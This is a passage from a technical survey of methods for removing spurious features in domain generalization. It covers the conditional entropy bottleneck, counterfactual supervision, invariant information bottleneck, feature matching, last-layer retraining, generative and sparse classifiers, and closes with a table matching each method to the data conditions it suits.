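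Nguyen and colleagues present their method's ability to handle nonlinear classifiers as an advantage over the earlier work. The claim is correct, because their proof never uses the form of the classifier, but the gain is modest. They still assume that the representation is a linear mixture of true and spurious features, and in a deep network most of the nonlinearity comes before the classifier.

Neither set of assumptions about the features implies the other. The two-bit example satisfies the discrete version of the assumptions in Nguyen and colleagues, but violates the data model of Theorem 4. Conversely, if cows vary in size and the background depends on size plus independent noise, the data can fit Theorem 4, but the true and spurious features remain dependent within the class. A practitioner who knows how the background arises should use Theorem 4 if it depends on the animal's features,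 or Theorem 1 if it depends only on the species, provided that the entropy assumption also holds.

The threshold r in Theorem 4 is much easier to set than the limit in Theorem 1, which is the entropy of a feature that the learner has yet to find. Ideally r equals q, which is zero when labels are clean and can otherwise be estimated by having experts relabel a sample. If r is above q, the objective can trade some accuracy for lower entropy, and if r is ½ and the classes are balanced, it permits a constant predictor. Lowering r until training can no longer meet it is also unsafe, because a spurious feature with extra information can push the error below q. In the XOR example, a threshold of 10% would exclude the true bits and keep the spurious one.

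## Other ways to remove spurious features

Penalties on H(Z) and H(Z|Y) both rely on an assumption about which features vary less. Some alternatives only estimate these penalties better. Others depend less on entropy, but they need either domains that differ, annotated data or a person to label edited examples.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Two years before CE-IRM, Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed almost the same entropy penalty without the invariance term. The objective is

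$$\min_Z\; I(X;Z|Y) - \gamma\, I(Y;Z).$$

The first term is the information that the representation contains about the input beyond what the label reveals. It expands to

$$I(X;Z|Y) = H(Z|Y) - H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|Y) - H(Z|X).$$

The second step holds because the encoder computes Z from X alone, so Z is independent of the label given X. If the encoder is deterministic and Z is discrete, H(Z|X) is zero and I(X;Z|Y) equals H(Z|Y). If the encoder adds noise of a fixed size to a continuous Z, the two differ by a constant, which is zero for the zero-entropy noise described earlier. Up to constants, the objective is therefore ordinary training with a weight β = 1/γ on H(Z|Y).

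Fischer also gives a practical estimate of the penalty. The distribution of Z within a class, p(z|y), is hard to compute because it averages over every input in the class. Fischer replaces it with a learned distribution b(z|y), which gives an upper bound:

$$I(X;Z|Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln e(z|x) - \ln b(z|y)\big].$$

Here e(z|x) is the encoder, including its noise. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(z|y) and b(z|y), so training b tightens the bound.

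Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, use a simple version of this bound. They add Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every coordinate of the penultimate layer, and let b(z|y) be a Gaussian with the same variance around a learned class mean μ_y. The penalty becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(X)-\mu_Y\|^2,$$

half the squared distance between an example and its class mean. For the earlier batch of two cows at 1 and 3 and two camels at −1 and −3, this is 0.5 nats. The exact value is about 0.34 nats; the bound is loose because each class has variance 2 once the noise is added, while b assumes 1. A single standard Gaussian for all classes, as in the ordinary variational bottleneck, would give 2.5 nats, because it also penalises the distance between cows and camels.

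This version fixes several weaknesses of CE-IRM's variance penalty. It doesn't affect the separation between classes, and it works even when a batch has only one example of a class. The classifier also receives the noisy Z, so shrinking the representation makes the predictions worse.

Fischer's ideal is a representation that contains all the information the input has about the label and nothing else. Meeting this ideal on the training data guarantees nothing about new domains, because the copy of the label discussed earlier meets it whichever features the network used.

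Fischer and Alemi tested the method on altered images, not on spurious features that change between domains. On CIFAR-10, their models classified over 80% of images correctly after an attack that changes each image slightly to cause errors, compared with 66% for the same network without the penalty. Eight of their 25 models, those with β above about 0.37, performed no better than chance. They attribute such failures to networks with too little capacity.

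### Counterfactual supervision

A better estimate of entropy doesn't help when the spurious feature has the lower entropy. Deng and Jia state exactly when IB-IRM fails for this reason. Suppose that the true features are bounded, strictly separable and satisfy support overlap. Pool the spurious features from all the training domains. If a linear rule can separate them perfectly by label, and H(Z_inv) > H(Z_sp) in each training domain, then ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail, whatever the error threshold. (The result also needs a test domain in which the spurious relation changes, which the theorem does not spell out.)

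Perfect separation can easily occur when the background has many dimensions. For example, if there are two classes and each has one fixed background in each domain, three domains give six background points. A linear rule can generally separate six points in six or more dimensions, however they are labelled.

Their remedy, counterfactual supervision, asks a person to label edited examples. It works as follows for a linear representation:

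1. Train IB-ERM, and use a singular value decomposition to separate the input directions that the representation uses from those it ignores.
2. Take one training example and make two edited copies. Set the used directions to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leave the ignored directions unchanged.
3. Ask a person to label both copies.
4. If the labels are the same, the used directions did not affect the label and are therefore spurious. Delete them from the data and start again. If the labels differ, keep the classifier.

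In the cow example, one copy might show the cow on very green ground and the other the same cow on very sandy ground. The person would label both copies "cow", so the learner would delete the background.

Deng and Jia prove that this procedure gives the lowest possible error in every permitted new domain when the threshold is set to the label noise rate q. The guarantee covers spurious features that depend on the true features or on the label. It also covers true features that depend on spurious ones, if the spurious ones are linearly separable in training. One training domain is enough, because the person supplies the information that other methods try to get from differences between domains.

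In one of Deng and Jia's synthetic problems, the true features have higher entropy than the spurious ones but also a much wider gap between the classes. With three training domains, ERM had an error rate of 18%, and adding an entropy penalty raised it to 50%. Counterfactual supervision reduced it to 11%, but with a standard deviation of 20 points. They blame such variation on using variance in place of entropy during training.

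On Colored MNIST, counterfactual supervision reached 60.0% accuracy and IB-IRM 43.8%. This comparison doesn't test the failure theorem, because the colours don't separate the labels perfectly. A deep network is harder to edit than a linear model, since a large change along one of its internal directions may produce a picture that nobody can label. Composite pictures of animals on different backgrounds are a more practical substitute, but someone must first suspect that the background is a spurious feature.

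### Penalising what the domain reveals about the label

If the spurious relation varies between domains, the domain labels can take the place of the person. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, combine such a comparison with compression:

$$\max_Z\; I(Y;Z) - \lambda\, I(Y;D|Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The middle term, H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z,D), is the invariance penalty introduced earlier, with D as the domain. To estimate it, the method trains two classifiers, one that receives only Z and one that also receives the domain, and subtracts the second classifier's loss from the first's. If grass indicates a cow more reliably in one country than in another, the second classifier has the lower loss, and the encoder can reduce the penalty by dropping the background. Unlike IRM's gradient penalty, this estimate also works with nonlinear classifiers.

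The compression term is meant to remove spurious features that pass the invariance test. Li, Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that may use only one feature. Invariance rules out features whose relation to the label varies across domains, and the classifier picks the most accurate of the rest. This is the true feature only if it predicts the label better than any spurious invariant feature. If colour matched the label 90% of the time in both domains of Colored MNIST, the classifier would pick colour.

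They don't prove a recovery theorem, but they tested the method on DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets, choosing hyperparameters by holding out one training domain at a time. Its average accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 63.2% for ERM and 64.0% for the best of the other 12 methods. On Colored MNIST it reached only 39.9%, far below the 75% that a model using only the digit would get. The method is also sensitive to β. On rotated digits with a linear classifier, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 61.1%.

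On CS-CMNIST it scored 74.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 71.8% for IB-IRM. The comparison is hard to trust because ERM scored 11.2% in this paper and 60.3% in the paper by Ahuja and colleagues. An ablation was meant to show how much each penalty contributes, but the same two test scores without each penalty (69.52% and 66.93%) appear for two different datasets, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.

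Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Generalization via Entropy Regularization*, arrive at a related penalty from a different direction. They want the distribution of labels at each value of Z to be the same in every domain. For this they minimise the mismatch between each domain's label distribution P_i and the prediction Q of one shared classifier:

$$\sum_{i=1}^m D_{KL}\big(P_i(Y|Z)\,\|\,Q(Y|Z)\big) = \sum_{i=1}^m \big[L_{CE}^{(i)} - H_i(Y|Z)\big].$$

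The entropy has a minus sign, so minimising this loss *maximises* H(Y|Z) within each domain, whereas cross-entropy training reduces it. The term also differs from a penalty on H(Z|Y). On its own, it would remove everything Z reveals about the label, so accuracy comes from the cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with balanced classes, the term reaches its optimum when all classes have the same distribution of Z.

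The full sum is a multiple of the penalty used by Li, Shen and colleagues. With m domains of equal size and the best possible shared classifier, the cross-entropies average H(Y|Z) and the entropies average H(Y|Z,D), so the sum is m·I(Y;D|Z). If the entropy term has a weight α instead of 1, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{CE} + \alpha\,(L_{CE} - H),$$

which is equivalent to λ = α/(1 − α). Zhao and colleagues use weights between 0.001 and 0.1, so λ is at most about 0.11, while Li, Shen and colleagues search between 1 and 100. According to the earlier calculation for AC-CMNIST, λ has to exceed about 14 before the digit beats the colour, even without an entropy penalty.

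The small weight may explain why the entropy term adds little. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on the pooled domains gave an average accuracy of 73.57%. Adding a discriminator, which makes the overall distribution of Z similar across domains, raised it to 75.31%. The entropy term and its supporting losses raised it only to 75.67%. The theory covers invariance across the training domains and does not bound the error in a new domain.

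### Comparing class means and covariances

For linear mixtures, one can find the invariant directions without training a network. Suppose X = S(Z_inv, Z_sp), as in the data model of Ahuja and colleagues. Any weight vector w on the input then gives

$$w\cdot X = a\cdot Z_{inv} + b\cdot Z_{sp}, \qquad (a,b) = S^\top w.$$

*Subspace recovery* aims to find every w with b = 0. Suppose, within each class, the true features have the same mean and covariance in every domain, while those of the spurious features vary. If the spurious features have class mean μᵢ in domain i, the class mean of w·X differs between domains i and j by b·(μᵢ − μⱼ). The method keeps only the w for which all these differences are zero.

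With m domains, the means of one class give at most m − 1 independent conditions on b. This is why the five spurious coordinates in Example 3 of the linear unit tests call for six domains. (The second class adds nothing here, because its means are the first class's means with the sign reversed.)

Covariances can need fewer domains. Suppose the two kinds of feature are independent given the label, and the inputs are X₁ = Z_inv + Z_sp and X₂ = Z_inv − Z_sp. Let Z_inv have variance 0.1 within each class in both domains, while the variance of Z_sp is 0.1 in domain A and 0.4 in domain B. The difference between the class covariance matrices is

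$$C_B - C_A = 0.3\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives zero, so the method keeps X₁ + X₂ = 2Z_inv, which contains no spurious feature. Two domains are enough for any number of spurious features if the change in their covariance matrix has full rank, meaning that it affects every spurious direction.

*Feature matching* applies the same idea to a learned representation by requiring the mean and covariance of Z given the label to agree across domains. This condition is easier to satisfy by accident. For example, if two independent spurious features have variances 0.1 and 0.4 in domain A, and 0.4 and 0.1 in domain B, their sum has variance 0.5 in both domains and so meets the condition.

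*Iterative feature matching* removes spurious features that survived earlier tests by accident by testing the remaining features on further domains. In the linear model with exact covariances, each pair of domains removes at least half of the remaining spurious dimensions if the change in covariance has full rank on those dimensions. Seven such pairs, or 14 domains, are therefore enough to remove 64 spurious dimensions, while comparing the means of one class could take 65 domains. With finite samples, some differences between domains will be noise.

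These guarantees also depend on the true features keeping the same distribution within each class across domains. If one camera photographs mostly calves and another mostly adult cows, matching may remove size even though it is a useful feature. A penalty on I(Y;D|Z) allows such a shift, as long as an animal of a given size is equally likely to be a cow in both domains.

### What comparisons between domains cannot detect

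Like IRM, all of these comparisons miss a spurious feature that behaves the same way in every training domain. Its means and covariances agree across domains, so feature matching has nothing to correct, and I(Y;D|Z) is zero. Li, Shao and colleagues, who use the same pair of penalties as the invariant information bottleneck, rule out this case by assuming that I(Y;D|Z) is positive for every spurious feature.

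A better statistic cannot solve this problem. Suppose shape and background are each one bit, each matches the label 90% of the time in every training domain, and the two are independent given the label. Swapping the two bits leaves the training distribution unchanged. In one new domain, shape might still match 90% of the time while background matches only 10%, and in another these figures might be reversed. A method that treats the two bits alike must produce the same classifier for both domains, so it cannot be best in both.

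Entropy doesn't distinguish the two bits either, because both have the same entropy given the label. The remaining methods rely on other assumptions or use more information.

### Keeping the features and retraining the last layer

Compression can also remove useful features. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* that the variational bottleneck applies the same pressure to every dimension of Z, and so suppresses subtle but useful features along with the noise, because both appear as weak variations.

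A simple calculation supports this for H(Z|Y). Suppose a cue agrees with the label 60% of the time. It provides 0.029 bits of information about the label and has 0.971 bits of entropy given the label, so on its own it lowers the total H(Y|Z) + βH(Z|Y) only if β is below about 0.03. A majority vote of 11 such cues, independent given the label, is right about 75% of the time. If an earlier layer computes the vote and passes on only the result, the limit on β rises to about 0.24. The filter therefore most readily removes weak cues that the network has not yet combined.

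Ning and colleagues pass the information that one layer classifies as noise to the next layer, which searches it for missed features. On a cement design task, their model explained 89.7% of the variance in the target for unseen formulations. However, they developed the method for small datasets from a single domain. They designed the noise branch to keep whatever else predicts the target, including spurious correlations, so a later layer could recover the background as well.

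Last-layer retraining avoids this loss by keeping the representation fixed and training a new classifier on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Suppose 90% of 500 cows stand on grass and 90% of 500 camels on sand, with the rest on the other background. Keeping 50 pictures of each combination of animal and background leaves 200 pictures, in which guessing the animal from the background is right exactly half the time. If background and shape are also independent within each class, the best classifier on these pictures ignores the background.

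Retraining requires background annotations and data that include cows on sand and camels on grass. The representation must also separate shape and background enough for a linear layer to use one without the other. Retraining therefore can't remove the spurious part of Z = aZ_inv + bZ_sp in the recovery theorem, because Z is a single number that mixes both features. Balancing the data is not always enough. In CF-CMNIST, colour is already balanced across the labels, but it still helps a classifier that can combine it with the digit.

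*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared several methods without using annotations of the spurious features, so its version of last-layer retraining balanced only the classes, by sampling equally from each. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 31.6%, slightly below ERM's 32.2%. On CelebA, it reached 68.9%, against ERM's 50.5%. Class balancing can help when class imbalance is linked to the spurious feature, but these results provide little evidence about retraining on data with balanced backgrounds.

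### Generative classifiers

Li, Kumar and Pathak propose a generative classifier, which learns the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), and predicts the class with the highest p(x|y)p(y). Such a classifier has to model the whole picture, including the animal, whereas an ordinary classifier can stop learning once it can predict most labels from the background. For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a new picture, they add noise to it and choose the class for which the model removes the noise best.

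The method needs neither domain labels nor annotations. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%. On Camelyon, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, it reached 90.8% accuracy at an unseen hospital, compared with 78.3% for ERM. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered average accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%. All the models were trained from scratch, so the gains may be smaller against a pretrained network.

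Modelling the input as well as the label does not by itself explain the improvement. In a further test on CivilComments with identical architectures, an ordinary classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Adding an objective that models the text without reference to its class gave 35.4%, while modelling the text within each class gave 61.4%.

A generative classifier is not guaranteed to ignore spurious features, and it relies on an assumption much like the one behind the H(Z|Y) filter. In a Gaussian example, the true feature is centred at +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a two-valued spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time. The class means are about 13.3 standard deviations apart for the true feature and 2.7 for the spurious one. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, gave the spurious feature almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic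 regression needed thousands.

When Li, Kumar and Pathak raised the true feature's standard deviation to 0.6, its class means were only 3.3 standard deviations apart. The generative method then did worse than logistic regression, both on data like the training set and on examples where the spurious feature pointed to the wrong class. So generative classifiers rely most on whichever feature is most consistent within a class, even if that feature is the background.

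They also take a lot of compute to run. The image model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary network, and it needed several passes for each class to classify a single picture.

### Sparse classifiers

A sparse classifier relies on a different prior: that the correct rule uses only a few input features. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse rules that depend on at most k of n features. If the true rule is of this kind and the labels are clean, then

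$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

training examples are enough. Here m is the number of examples, d measures how flexible the rules are on any k features, and C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every sparse rule that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε in the new domain. The search for the right features is cheap: going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the term k log n.

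The guarantee requires the new domain to have the same distribution as the training data over the features that the learned rule or the true rule uses. Other features may change in any way. If the learned rule uses the background and the background changes, the guarantee no longer applies. Sparsity limits how many features must stay stable but doesn't identify the stable ones, because a rule that uses only the background is as sparse as one that uses only the shape.

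A second version of the theorem allows the relevant features to shift but needs more data. It assumes that any event with probability at least ε in the new domain has at least r times that probability in training. Suppose shape determines the label, and the background conflicts with it in 10% of training pictures and 90% of new ones. Then r = 1/9, and the number of examples needed grows at least ninefold. If the background never conflicts with the label in training, r is zero and no amount of data is enough for a rule that uses the background.

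The theory suits tables with meaningful columns better than images, where each pixel means little by itself. Aaronson and colleagues extend it to rules that depend on a few directions in the input, which don't have to line up with the columns. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to n rather than log n.

### Matching the method to the data

The table is for readers who have already trained a model with ERM and want to know what to try next. If several rows apply, last-layer retraining usually takes the least compute to test, since it reuses the trained network.

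| What you know about the data | Method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| You can annotate the spurious feature, and some examples conflict with it | Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | The representation may not hold the true feature separately |
| The spurious relation varies clearly between domains | IRM or a penalty on I(Y;D\|Z) | A small difference between domains needs a very large penalty weight |
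| The same, and the input is a linear mixture | Subspace recovery or iterative feature matching | The true features may also shift within a class |
| The spurious relation is the same in all domains, labels are clean, and the true feature varies less within a class | A penalty on H(Z\|Y), estimated with the conditional entropy bottleneck | Loss of weak but useful features |
| The spurious feature is a linear function of the true ones plus independent noise, and labels are clean | IB-ERM | A network can shrink Z without removing anything |
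| The spurious feature has the lower entropy, and people can label edited examples | Counterfactual supervision | Edited pictures may be impossible to label |
| Nobody can name the spurious feature, but the true one is very consistent within a class | Generative classifier | High running cost, and sometimes lower average accuracy |
| The inputs are named columns, only a few determine the label, and these will stay stable | Sparse classifier | The learned rule may use a column that changes |
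| You will reuse the representation for other labels | No compression; retrain the last layer for each task | Each task needs its own balanced data |
| The spurious feature always agrees with the label in training and has the lower entropy | New data or composite pictures that break the link | Composites may introduce new artefacts |
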